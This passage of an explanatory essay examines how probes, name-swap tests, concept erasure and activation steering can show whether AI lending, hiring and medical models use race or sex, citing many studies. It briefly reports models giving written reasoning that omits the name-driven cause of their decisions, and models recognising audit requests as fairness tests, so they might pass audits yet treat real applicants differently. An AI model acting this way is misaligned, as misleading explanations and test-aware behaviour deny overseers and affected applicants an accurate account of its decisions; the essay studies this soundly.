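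Those networks had learned to recognise race because the researchers trained them to. Another of the researchers' experiments is more relevant to discrimination claims. They took a network trained only to detect disease, froze it, and trained a new final layer to predict race from its activations. This layer, which is in effect a probe, reached an AUC of 0.86. The researchers said the ability to predict race was not itself the important issue. They warned that if a model secretly used race to misclassify Black patients, radiologists viewing the same images would not be able to tell.

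Later studies have found the same kind of information in many medical models. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that networks for X-rays, retinal images and skin images encode age, race and sex. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared a probe with three experienced radiologists on 480 chest X-rays and concluded that the model encoded these attributes beyond human levels.

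Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, replied to the frozen-network experiment that two tasks can rely on the same activations but weight them differently, as the 3q model and the probe for g would if each needed both numbers. A network could then be safe for diagnosis even though its activations predict race perfectly. They compared a positive probe to a medical test with 100% sensitivity but unknown specificity, because it catches every model that uses race, but nobody knows how often it also flags models that do not. They applied the same test to networks that had not been trained on medical images, including one with random weights, and concluded that the test could not establish that a model uses race.

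Glocker and colleagues also examined why one of these models had different error rates for different groups. At a setting that wrongly cleared 20% of sick patients overall, it wrongly cleared 25% of Black patients in one hospital's data. When they resampled the test patients so that the racial groups had similar ages and rates of disease, that figure fell to 21%. Much of the disparity therefore came from who was in the test data, as in the example where q differs by group. But the model still missed more cases of fluid around the lungs among Black patients after a similar adjustment.

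The disagreement has continued. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI* has a section headed "Algorithmic encoding of attributes leads to fairness gaps", which presents encoding as the cause. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* proposes testing this for each model, by varying how strongly the model encodes an attribute and checking whether fairness measures change with it.

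Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, made the most extensive comparison. They used 230,697 X-rays from 60,518 patients at a Boston hospital, six pretrained models, 24 patient attributes and ten findings, such as an enlarged heart. For each attribute, they measured how well a probe could recover it. They then subtracted the part of the activations that the attribute linearly predicted, trained a new classifier for each finding, and measured how much accuracy fell.

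| Attribute | How well a probe recovered it | AUC lost after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | AUC 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | AUC 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | AUC 0.774 | 0.018 |
| Age | 55.5% of variance explained | 0.012 |

Sex was the easiest attribute to recover but contributed almost nothing to the diagnoses, while heart failure was harder to recover and contributed the most. Age was easy to recover and useful, which makes sense because many of the findings become more common with age. The best predictor of an attribute's contribution was how strongly it was associated with the finding in the patients' records.

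A similar pattern seems likely in hiring, where age correlates with years of experience. A model that rewards or penalises long experience will probably have activations that predict age. Under Hazen Paper, relying on experience would not by itself be intentional age discrimination.

However, Kim and colleagues do not show that the models ignored race. They retrained the classifier after removing each attribute, so other features could replace it. They also measured accuracy, whereas a discrimination claim is about decisions. If repayment depends only on q, the model that computes 3q + 0.5g will become more accurate when it loses g, even though g had been causing it to deny loans to Black applicants. The paper describes its measure as associational and limited to linear use. Its better-supported result is that how easily an attribute can be recovered is different from how useful it is for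 prediction.

Unequal performance was also a separate issue. The models' AUC was about 0.07 higher for the best-served of four racial groups than for the worst-served, and removing race barely changed that gap.

In clinical text, too, some of what a probe detects in a model may be what doctors put in their notes. Liu and colleagues used probes to find patients' recorded race in a language model's activations. They also trained a separate classifier to guess race from finished hospital summaries. It was right 29.9% of the time on summaries the model had written and 29.8% of the time on those written by people, compared with 20% by chance.

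### When a probe finds nothing

A lender might respond with its own probe, find that it does no better than chance, and claim that its model contains no information about race. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) shows why that claim can be wrong.

They trained networks on tweets for tasks such as predicting whether the removed emoji had been positive or negative. Half of the tweets came from each demographic group, so guessing was right 50% of the time. Probes could nevertheless recover race with 64.5% accuracy from the network that predicted emoji, while a network that predicted whether a tweet mentioned another user gave away gender (60.1%) and age group (59.4%). (The race labels were themselves estimates, based partly on dialect, which probably made race easier to recover.)

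Elazar and Goldberg then tried to hide the attributes. During training, a second classifier, called an adversary, tried to predict the attribute from the activations, while the main network learned to make it fail. The adversary's accuracy ended up at about 50%, no better than chance. But when they froze the network and trained a new classifier with the same design as the adversary, it predicted race with 56% accuracy on the emoji task and 63.1% on the mention task. It predicted gender with 58.5% accuracy and age with 57.3%. The network had learned to make one particular adversary fail without removing all the information about the attributes.

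Elazar and Goldberg also concluded from their results that classifiers trained on text "likely condition on" demographic attributes, but their probes could not show that. Two years later they both co-wrote *Amnesic Probing*, which warns against inferring from a successful probe that a model uses the attribute.

A probe can also miss an attribute if it is applied to the wrong activations. Liu and colleagues trained a model to hide race in its activations at the last token of the prompt, and a probe there then scored 20.3%, which is indistinguishable from chance. A probe on the average over all tokens still scored roughly 32%, about the same as before the training. The type of probe matters too. After Kim and colleagues removed the linear traces of sex and race from their X-ray models, a small neural network could still recover sex with an AUC of 0.97 and race with an AUC of 0.91.

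A probe can also fail for lack of data. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* derives the smallest share of texts that must carry a demographic cue before an audit can reliably detect anything:

α* ≈ 2.05 × (z₁ + z₂) / (s√n)

Here n is the number of texts, and s is the distance between the two groups' activations in standard deviations. The values z₁ and z₂ depend on how often the auditor will accept a false alarm or a missed signal. For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, they add up to about 2.49. If s is 1 and the auditor has 400 texts, about 26% of them must contain a cue. With 10,000 texts, 5% is enough. If the share of texts with a cue is below the threshold, the paper recommends reporting that the audit was "underpowered", because the audit has not shown that the model is unbiased.

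If no classifier could recover race from everything that feeds into the decision, then the decision could not depend on race, as Elazar and Goldberg note. That would be strong evidence for the lender. But a failed probe shows only that one classifier, using one dataset, did not recover race from one set of activations.

### How far a positive probe should move a court

The value of evidence depends on how much more often it turns up when a claim is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio is the first rate divided by the second. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is worthless, because it is equally common either way.

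Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95% of models that use race test positive on a probe for race, and so do 90% of models that don't use it. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Suppose also that a court, based on the other evidence, puts the probability that this lender's model uses race at 30%. Among 1,000 such models, 300 use race, and 285 of those test positive. The other 700 don't use race, but 630 of them also test positive. Of the 915 models that test positive, 285 use race, or about 31%, so the expert's positive result raises the court's estimate by about one percentage point.

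None of these studies measured the real rates for lending or hiring models, so the true ratio could be higher. But the evidence fits fairly well with both rates being high and close together. Ravichander and colleagues' probes did almost as well on models for which tense was useless, and Kim and colleagues recovered race from all six of their models, with AUCs between 0.71 and 0.90.

An expert can't solve this problem by running more probes on the same model, because successive layers largely pass on the same information. If she probed 40 layers and treated each positive result as independent evidence, she would be counting one weak fact 40 times. The ratio would grow to 0.95/0.90 raised to the 40th power, or nearly 9, and the court's 30% would wrongly rise to 79%.

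Requiring a stronger probe result doesn't help much either. If a probe had to reach an AUC of 0.9 to count as positive, sex would pass in the X-ray study and heart failure would fail, when the reverse would be correct. Among the 22 binary attributes in that study, those that were easier to recover did tend to contribute more to the diagnoses, with a rank correlation of about 0.5. Van Koevering and Field found a similar pattern. Wording was easier to decode than the gender of a name, and it was the wording that changed the output. But the relationship is too weak to show that a particular model used a particular attribute.

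With the same invented numbers, a negative result would be more informative than a positive one. Only 15 of the 300 models that use race would test negative, and so would 70 of the 700 that do not, so a negative result would lower the probability of use from 30% to about 18%. Ravichander and colleagues also observe that a negative result can be more informative. This depends on having a good probe, though. If the lender's probe flagged only 50% of models that use race and 45% of those that do not, a negative result would lower the probability only to 28%.

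### When a positive probe is worth more

A positive probe would be stronger evidence if models that do not use race rarely produced one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 95% of models that use race test positive but only 20% of the others do. The court's 30% would then rise to 67%.

The most direct way to find out is to probe other models that do the same job with the same kind of inputs. If a probe can recover race from one vendor's screening model but barely from four competitors' models that predict job performance equally well, the prediction evidently doesn't require encoding race, and the vendor needs to explain why its model does. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* found a difference of this kind between two networks given the same chest X-rays. Male and female patients separated visibly along all four of the main directions in which one network's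 activations varied, while the other network showed no obvious separation. Such a difference could still have an innocent cause, such as different pretraining data, but it rules out the defence that all comparable models encode the attribute to the same degree.

If a lender adapts a pretrained model to its own past decisions and keeps a copy of the original, the expert can also probe both versions and compare the results. If race was equally easy to recover from both, the information probably came from pretraining. If race became much easier to recover during the adaptation, it may have helped the model learn to imitate the lender's decisions.

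Elazar and Goldberg found some evidence that a network represents an attribute more strongly when the attribute helps with its task. When they changed the training data so that 80% of positive tweets came from one racial group and 80% of negative tweets from the other, the accuracy of their race probe rose from 64.5% to 73.5%, even though they trained and tested the probe on balanced data. For age, however, the same change raised accuracy only from 59.4% to 59.7%, so a flat result would not show that the lender's model did not use the attribute.

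The expert should also check how accurately the legitimate qualifications alone predict race. In the example where q differs by group, q alone gives 67% accuracy, so a probe that achieves 67% on the lender's activations has detected nothing beyond the qualifications. A probe that achieves 95% has detected additional information, which might be g. Only an intervention on the model can show whether it gives g a weight of 0.5 or 0.

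The starting probability that a model uses the attribute also matters, and it should not be set too low. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* that in experiments by Neplenbroek and colleagues, the demographics that language models inferred from stereotyped cues also shaped their answers. Some models use attributes that a probe can detect, so a positive result is a good reason to test whether the model uses the attribute.

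## Which tests can show that the model used the attribute?

To show that the model used the attribute, an expert has to change the application or the activations that the model computes from it, and see whether the decision changes. Changing the application, for instance by swapping the applicant's name, needs only black-box access, and a jury can easily follow the result. Editing activations can test cues that the expert can't vary in an application, but it is easier to get wrong.

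### Changing only the name

A paired-input test compares a model's decisions on two inputs that differ only in a signal of the protected attribute. Economists have long tested human employers this way, by sending matched résumés under different names. They can't send one recruiter the same résumé twice without revealing the test, so they compare averages over many applications. With software, the expert can submit the same application under two names. If the software always returns the same output for the same input, the name must have caused any difference, as Cook and Kazinnik point out.

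Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* They wrote four pairs of fictional candidates for each of 6,006 real US job postings, which gave 24,024 pairs. Each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one candidate had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black one. Fourteen language models then answered "yes" or "no" on whether to offer each candidate a phone interview. Four of the results appear below, where a positive gap means the model favoured white names.

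| Model (release) | Gap in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | Pairs where only the white name passed | Pairs where only the Black name passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (May 2023) | +2.12 (1.82 to 2.43) | 953 | 443 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (July 2024) | −3.01 (−3.50 to −2.51) | 1,460 | 2,183 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (March 2026) | −0.14 (−0.48 to 0.21) | 871 | 904 |
| GLM-5.1 (April 2026) | −1.60 (−1.91 to −1.29) | 511 | 895 |

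GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, was the only one that favoured white names. Of the other thirteen, nine significantly favoured Black names (seven after correcting for the number of models tested) and four showed no significant gap. Title VII protects white applicants as well as Black ones, so an employer would have reason to worry about a gap in either direction.

Only the pairs that received different answers contribute to the gap. For GPT-3.5-turbo it is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12%. If race made no difference, these split pairs should favour each group about equally often. McNemar's test measures the departure from an even split:

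χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here b and c are the two counts in the table. When race makes no difference, the result exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. The result is about 186 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.6 for GPT-5.4-mini.

Yet GPT-5.4-mini split 1,775 pairs (7.4%), more than GPT-3.5-turbo did. Changing the name changed its decision in these pairs, but the changes didn't consistently favor one race. The model may be sensitive to small changes in the text. A single split pair is therefore weak evidence that race mattered, and the expert also needs to know how often two white names produce different answers. To test one claimant's rejection, she could submit the claimant's application under 50 white names and 50 Black ones. If it passed with 45 of the white names and 10 of the Black ones, a quirk of one name could not explain the result.

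### What a name test can miss

Race might not explain it either, because names also signal class. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test suite for hiring, lending and medical decisions, calls its name lists a "deliberately coarse" proxy for this reason. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) adds that a name can mix ancestry or class with broader cultural cues. An expert can reduce the ambiguity by including white names that people associate with low incomes. If the model marks those names down just as much, class is the likelier explanation.

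Pairs can also differ in more than the name. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) compared male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. Every model tested estimated higher salaries for the male versions, by 1.0% to 2.8% on average. But the male versions also used words like "decisive", and the female versions used words like "empathetic". When the researchers varied this wording separately on 300 résumés, the name, title and pronouns had no detectable effect in GPT-4o-mini. In the cases where they did have a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap.

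More seriously, the expert can't vary every proxy. Suppose she resubmits Derek Mobley's application under a typically white name. If the software infers race from his Morehouse degree, both versions will get the same low score and the test will show no difference. If she replaces Morehouse with another college, she changes his education as well as the racial cue. As Chen and Xiao found, the cue may also be spread through a passage about community work, which has no obvious "white" equivalent. She also can't rely on a single cue, since cues for the same group are not interchangeable, as *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) confirms.

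The format of the test matters too. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. None of its 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was significant after correction. However, being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to any demographic effect in the study. When a model was shown four identical profiles under different names, it always ranked them as ties. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models usually described it as a test of fairness or bias. A vendor's software could pass a test this easy to recognize and still treat real applicants differently.

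### When does a postcode count as race?

If a paired-input test shows that a loan decision changes with the applicant's postcode, the lender can answer that a postcode isn't a race. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) offers a way to settle the factual part of that argument. The paper defines a system as making proxy use of an attribute if the result of some intermediate step in its computation is strongly associated with the attribute and influences the output.

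Their main example is a bank that knows applicants' postcodes but not their race. In a slightly simplified version, there are four postcodes of equal size. Everyone in w1 and w2 is white, and everyone in b1 and b2 is Black. One bank lends only in w1 and w2. Another lends only in w1 and b1, perhaps because both are suburbs. Both banks use the postcode, and anyone could work out an applicant's race from it. But only the first bank is using a proxy, because whether an applicant lives in w1 or w2 coincides exactly with race, whereas whether they live in w1 or b1 gives no information about race.

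Datta and colleagues measure the association between the result of a step, X, and the attribute, Z, as follows:

d = 1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X,Z)

H(X|Z) is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about X for someone who knows Z, and H(X,Z) is the uncertainty about both together. For the bank that lends in w1 and w2, each value determines the other, so d is 1. For the suburban bank, neither value helps to predict the other, so d is 1 − (1 + 1)/2 = 0. The complete postcode determines race, but race leaves one bit of uncertainty about which of two postcodes someone lives in, so d is 1 − (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

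The measure works in both directions because almost every model would fail a rule based only on how well the inputs predict race. A probe measures only that direction.

Datta and colleagues measure influence by replacing the step's result with the result for another person chosen at random and calculating how often the decision changes. For the bank that lends in w1 and w2, half of all people would have the opposite result, so the influence is 0.5.

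The definition also covers a bank that hides its use of race. Suppose half the people in every postcode want a loan, and the bank makes offers to people in white postcodes who want one and people in Black postcodes who don't. Half of each group gets an offer, so the overall figures look equal. But the bank's program still contains a step that sorts applicants by race, and reversing the result of that step reverses every decision.

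Datta and colleagues say that people must still decide whether a particular proxy use is acceptable, because the law excuses some uses on grounds such as business necessity. Their method analyses the steps of a program, such as a decision tree or a regression, and can miss a large number of weak proxies that matter only in combination. A large neural network has no readable step that checks, for example, whether a postcode is mostly white, so researchers have to find the corresponding pattern in the activations and intervene on it.

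### Erasing race from the activations

Concept erasure removes the part of the activations that carries an attribute. In the simplest version, the expert finds a direction v along which the groups differ and scales it to length 1, so that the squares of its numbers add up to 1. The product v·h then measures how far an applicant's activations h extend in that direction, and she subtracts that amount:

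h′ = h − (v·h)v

In the lender's two-number model, q is the qualification and g is +1 for white applicants and −1 for Black ones. The race direction is v = (0, 1). A Black applicant with q = 2 has h = (2, −1), so v·h = −1 and erasure gives h′ = (2, −1) + (0, 1) = (2, 0). If the model computes 3q + 0.5g, erasure raises her score from 5.5 to the passing score of 6 and lowers an equally qualified white applicant's score from 6.5 to 6. If the model computes 3q, both applicants score 6 before and after erasure. Erasure can therefore distinguish two models that give identical probe results.

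Setting g to zero works here because zero is halfway between the groups. Suppose instead that g is 5 for white applicants and 3 for Black ones, and that the score is 3q + 0.5g − 2. This model makes exactly the same decisions as 3q + 0.5g did. But if the expert now sets g to zero, both applicants score 4 and the model rejects them, because it relies on a g of roughly 4. The affine variant of erasure avoids this by setting the component to a fixed value b instead of zero:

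h′ = h − (v·h − b)v

With b = 4, the midpoint between the groups, both applicants score 6.

### Karvonen and Marks on hiring

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) used paired inputs to find bias in hiring decisions and affine erasure to trace it to race and gender. They gave models real résumés from information technology workers and changed only the name and pronouns. Every prompt included one of four versions of an instruction not to discriminate.

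With a bare prompt, the four open models had racial gaps of no more than about 2 percentage points. Later prompts added the company's name, the location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page, as a real employer might. Some prompts also limited the model to accepting the top 10% of candidates. With these additions, the open models and three commercial ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, showed gaps of up to 12 points in interview rates. The gaps always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. With Meta's description, the gap in the Mistral model grew from 2 points to 11. Deleting the passages about diversity from that description made little difference.

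*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) used an automated search and found similar race and gender biases on the same dataset. The biases are also in the same direction as those Gao and colleagues found in newer models, but the gaps are several times larger. An audit with a generic prompt may therefore understate the bias in a system that uses an employer's own prompt.

The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name and pronouns changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. In one example, it accepted a candidate called Tamika Williams and rejected one called Todd Baker with an otherwise identical résumé. It noted the military background and dated format of both, but treated them as minor concerns for Williams and as grounds for rejecting Baker. An employer may sincerely offer such an explanation as its legitimate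 reason even if the explanation is inaccurate.

Karvonen and Marks also tested a hidden cue to race. They added membership of a university alumni network to anonymised résumés, using either historically Black universities (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly white ones (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured the Howard and Morehouse candidates, the opposite of what Mobley alleges about Workday's software. Gaps reached 7.6 points across this test and another with a highly selective employer.

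These colleges differ in prestige and other respects, so the gap alone doesn't show that the models inferred race. The erasure test provides better evidence. The race and gender directions came from a separate set of short artificial scenarios unrelated to colleges. Setting the activations to the midpoint along these directions, for every word and at every layer, shrank the college gap too. That would be surprising if the models had been responding only to prestige.

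Across all of Karvonen and Marks's tests of the open models, the edit typically left gaps below 1 point, and always below 2.5. But it also lowered scores on a broad knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points. In the realistic setting, the share of candidates accepted by one Gemma model rose from 53.5% to 67.0%, while Mistral's fell from 39.7% to 32.9%. Karvonen and Marks attribute these shifts mainly to the correction of bias. However, moving both groups to a midpoint should leave the overall rate roughly unchanged, so the edit probably changed something else too. The simpler method, which sets the components to zero, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

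### When erasure removes too much

An edit meant to remove race may also remove legitimate information correlated with it, so a changed decision doesn't prove that race was the cause.

The lender's 3q model, which ignores g, shows how this can happen. Suppose again that g is +1 or −1, that white applicants have a q of 1, 2 or 3, and that Black applicants have a q of 0, 1 or 2. The average activations are (2, 1) for white applicants and (1, −1) for Black applicants. If the expert uses the difference, (1, 2), as her race direction, it includes some qualification as well as race. When she applies the midpoint edit, a white applicant with q = 2 moves from (2, 1) to (1.5, 0), and his score drops from 6 to 4.5. A Black applicant with the same q moves from (2, −1) to (2.3, −0.4), and her score rises from 6 to 6.9. The model scored these two applicants the same before the edit, so the expert created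 the difference, but she might easily report it as proof that the model used race.

She can avoid this error by computing the direction from matched pairs that differ only in the racial cue. Here that gives (2, 1) − (2, −1) = (0, 2), which contains no q. Some attributes can't be separated this cleanly. Nobody can have 30 years of work experience at 25, so an edit that removes age from the activations will probably remove some information about experience too.

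Making the edit stronger or weaker doesn't solve the problem. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) explains that stronger interventions may remove a property more completely but also do more damage to everything else. A weak edit may leave enough information about race in the activations for the model to keep using it, and the test would then wrongly clear the lender. If the edit is strong, decisions may change for reasons unrelated to race, and the test would wrongly implicate the lender.

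### Testing one task and testifying about another

*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) examines how far an erasure result carries over from one task to another. Nguyen and Tan gave two small models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, simple profiles of university and job applicants whose names suggested they were white, Black, Latino or Asian. In admissions, Gemma accepted 62% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants, though both groups had the same range of qualifications.

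The researchers looked for a "race subspace", a set of directions within the activations, by swapping its contents between two applicants. They adjusted the subspace to make the swap affect the decision in the same way as exchanging the applicants' names. The best subspace for Gemma reproduced the effect of a name change 85% of the time in admissions and 84% in hiring. This test is close to Datta and colleagues' measure of influence, and it gives much better evidence of use than a probe because the researchers chose the subspace for its effect on the decision.

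The researchers then replaced each applicant's values in the subspace with an average over all races. Their bias score measures how much the model's decisions vary when the same qualifications are paired with each of four races. It ranges from 0 (no variation) to 50. For Gemma, averaging reduced the score from 13.5 to 5.8 in admissions and from 8.6 to 5.3 in hiring.

Their comparison edits show that such a score can be misleading on its own. When they deleted 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions at random, the bias score fell to a perfect 0 because the model rejected everybody. In LLaMA's hiring decisions, averaging race increased the disparity, raising the acceptance rate for white applicants from 50% to 84.5% and cutting the rate for Asian applicants from 83% to 20%.

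Nguyen and Tan next applied the subspace they had found in Gemma's admissions decisions to other settings.

- **Hiring instead of admissions.** The bias score fell from 7.3 to 2.7. The researchers count this as a success, but deleting random dimensions also reduced it to 4.0, so much of the improvement may have had nothing to do with race.
- **A bulleted list instead of a paragraph.** The information was almost the same, but the edit cut the overall acceptance rate from 41% to 4%.
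- **Race stated outright instead of implied by a name.** The bias score fell from 22.3 to 4.8, but averaging all the activations at that layer, whether related to race or not, reduced it to 5.1.

The LLaMA subspace did not transfer usefully to any other setting tested. Karvonen and Marks had more success with transfer, perhaps because their models were larger or because they edited every layer instead of one. *Tracing the Latent Threads* also concludes that researchers need to locate these representations separately in each model.

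An expert should therefore be reluctant to testify about a system she hasn't tested. Suppose she finds a race subspace with prompts she wrote herself, erases it from the lender's system and sees no change in the decisions. The model could still be using race, because it may represent race differently when it processes the lender's forms, but the lender will say that it isn't. If the decisions do change, the subspace may have contained something other than race in this setting. Her conclusions are safest when she has tested the same version of the model, with the lender's prompt, on the same kind of application. If the lender has since updated its model, she will need the old version.

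Cook and Kazinnik's mortgage study is closer to the lending case. The researchers gave five models 197 simulated applications with full financial details, changing only the stated race. On average, every model quoted Black applicants a higher interest rate, by 5 to 32 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). When the researchers replaced the stated race with a university, the gap was 1 to 16 basis points. Inside Mistral, an open model, the race direction showed up mainly in the last few layers when the task was to approve or reject. When the task was to set an interest rate, it was also prominent in very early layers. These findings show where the model holds information about race, but not that it used that information in its decisions.

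To reduce the gap, Cook and Kazinnik used a form of activation steering, adding a multiple of the race direction to the activations for one group. Mistral's average gap fell from 14 basis points to 3.9, and the number of applications with any gap fell from 52 to 19. These reductions are less conclusive because the researchers tried 21 strengths, from −0.2 to 0.2, and kept whichever gave the smallest gap on the simulated applications. Zero was one of the options, so the average gap could not get worse. The result shows that pushing the activations along the race direction can offset a gap in interest rates, but not that the model's own representation of race had caused the gap.

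### Controls for a sound test

The most persuasive design combines the two methods. If swapping the name changes the decision, but no longer does so after the expert erases race from the activations, the name probably affected the decision through the model's representation of race. The expert needs several controls for this inference to hold.

- **Repeats.** She should run identical applications more than once, because many systems give varying answers even at their most predictable setting. Swapping names within one racial group shows how much any change of name matters.
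- **Planted effects.** A null result means little unless the test could have found something. Vohra and Ravikiran built artificial disparities of known size into their triage rankings. They recovered one of 0.50 places as 0.48, but could not distinguish disparities of 0.10 or less from zero.
- **A check on the cue.** Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group behind each résumé. The models recognised the Black versions almost every time and the white versions 8% of the time, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell. A "Black versus white" comparison on those résumés is closer to "Black versus unstated".
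- **Separate data.** The expert should find the race direction, and choose the strength of any edit, on one set of applications and then measure the effect on another.
- **Comparison edits.** Erasing random directions of the same number and size shows how much any disturbance changes the decisions. She should report acceptance rates for each group, so that a model that rejects everyone doesn't pass for a fair one.
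- **A check on completeness.** *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) recommends testing the edited activations with separate probes that have never trained on such activations. If the erasure worked, these probes should be reduced to guessing. The decision model must stay frozen too, since retraining would let it find substitutes for what the expert removed.
- **A check on damage.** Probes for legitimate qualifications, such as experience or income, should work as well after the edit as before it. If they don't, the expert can't tell whether a changed decision is due to race or to the lost qualifications.
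- **A plan fixed in advance.** An expert who can choose among dozens of names, prompts, layers and strengths will sooner or later find a combination that suits her client. She should write down the main comparison before seeing any results, and disclose every other test she ran.

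## What if decisions look equal but internal tests find bias?

Name tests and activation edits sometimes give different results. For example, an expert might find that swapping the names on a set of applications barely changes the model's decisions, but that shifting its activations towards one racial group turns approvals into denials. This would show that the model could treat people differently in some circumstances, but not that it has treated any applicant worse. The result's value as evidence depends largely on how far the expert had to shift the activations.

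### How steering works

Activation steering means adding a chosen vector to a model's activations while it processes an input, then observing whether the output changes. Researchers can use it to shrink a gap between groups, but they can also use it to look for a bias that name tests miss. The simplest version is:

h′ = h + αμ

Here h is one applicant's list of activations at some layer, α is the strength of the push, and μ is the average difference in activations between the Black-name and white-name versions of matched applications. A positive α pushes the activations towards the Black-name average, and a negative α towards the white-name average.

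In the lender's two-number model, g is +1 for white applicants and −1 for Black ones, so μ is (2, −1) − (2, 1) = (0, −2). A push of strength 1 moves a white applicant from (2, 1) to (2, −1), the position of an equally qualified Black applicant. If the model computes 3q + 0.5g, her score falls from 6.5 to 5.5 and she loses the loan, but if it computes 3q, her score stays at 6. A push of strength 40 moves her to (2, −79), even though every applicant's g is either +1 or −1.

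### Equal approvals that a push can reverse

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, by Jagdish Tripathy and Marcus Buckmann, examines this situation in mortgage lending. Both work at the Bank of England, but the paper is a preliminary draft and gives their own views, not the Bank's.

The researchers gave Google's Gemma-3-12B, an open model with 48 layers, 1,500 pairs of invented loan applications. Each application listed a name, a credit score band, an income, a loan amount, a loan-to-value ratio and a county. The two applications in a pair differed only in the name, which came from a list of 15 typically white names or 15 typically Black ones. The model could answer only A (approve) or B (deny).

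The model approved 27.27% of the applications with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names. The decisions differed in only 22 pairs, 12 in favour of the white name and 10 in favour of the Black one, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.83. Those counts imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.5 to +0.7 percentage points for the gap, so a large gap is unlikely, at least with this prompt. The model's confidence, measured as the difference between its internal scores for the two letters, didn't differ significantly between white and Black names either. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model does not use demographic information when it makes these decisions, and a lender would want its own expert to say roughly the same.

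But the activations differed. The length of μ grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 near the end, then fell to about 8 in the final layer. The researchers interpret this as a racial signal that the model amplifies and then suppresses.

However, μ was only about 1% of the size of the activations at both layer 24 and layer 46, so much of its growth between those layers seems to come from activations getting larger in general. Size is also a poor guide to influence. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports no meaningful relationship between the size of such a difference and how well steering with it worked across 50 behaviours. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a better predictor is whether the differences for individual pairs point the same way.

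Tripathy and Buckmann therefore tested the influence of μ directly. In a sample of 100 pairs, Gemma approved 32 applicants with white names. They pushed those 32 towards the Black average, one layer at a time, at strengths from 5 to 40. This had little effect in the early and late layers, but a push of strength 40 in layers 18 to 24 turned almost all 32 approvals into denials.

They then took the difference vector from layer 46 and added it at layer 24, which reversed all 32 approvals at a strength of only 10. They concluded that the late layers still carry information that could change decisions, even though pushes in those layers do little. But the vector from layer 46 is much longer than layer 24's own, so a strength of 10 is a much bigger push than it would be with layer 24's vector.

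The effect was also lopsided, because pushing denied applicants towards the other group rarely produced approvals, whichever group they started in. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the hidden bias works in one racial direction, but that conclusion needs more support. Comparing white approvals with Black denials changes both the starting decision and the direction of the push. If any large disturbance makes Gemma deny applications, it will turn approvals into denials and leave existing denials unchanged. A fairer comparison would push approved applicants with Black names towards the white average, but the paper's description of that result is unclear.

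A placebo test addresses part of this concern. The researchers computed new vectors from pairs of names within one racial group, and these were much less effective at reversing approvals. However, the new vectors were much shorter, so applying them at the same strength changed the model's internal state less.

Nobody has established what else μ contains. Tripathy and Buckmann searched four layers with sparse autoencoders and found no pattern that clearly corresponded to race. They suggest that the information may be spread over many patterns, or that a dictionary of about 16,000 patterns was too small. For now, μ is known only as the average difference between two lists of 15 names, which may differ in class as well as race.

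Results in other models were mixed. Qwen2.5-14B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, also approved both groups at similar rates. Steering could reverse its decisions, but it worked best on applicants with Black names, the opposite of the pattern in Gemma, and in later layers. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B also treated the groups equally, but steering did not reliably reverse its decisions. At the layers where steering had an effect, the model put less than half of its probability on the two permitted letters, so it was no longer really answering the question. An expert who looked only at which letter scored higher could have mistaken this for a change of decision.

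### Would any large push have done the same?

Since μ is about 1% of the size of Gemma's activations, a push of strength 40 is about 40% as large as the activations. Two more versions of the lender's model show why that matters. The first computes 3q + 0.05g. The second computes 3q and subtracts 0.1 for each point that g is below −5. Suppose a white applicant and a Black applicant both have q = 2.1. The first version gives the white applicant 6.35 and the Black applicant 6.25, and the second gives both 6.3, so both versions approve both people.

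A push of strength 40 changes the white applicant's g from 1 to −79. Her score falls to 2.35 in the 0.05g version and to −1.1 in the version with the deduction, so both now reject her. But only the 0.05g version uses race for real applicants. It would approve a white applicant with q = 1.99 and reject an equally qualified Black one. The deduction never applies to real applicants, because none has a g below −1.

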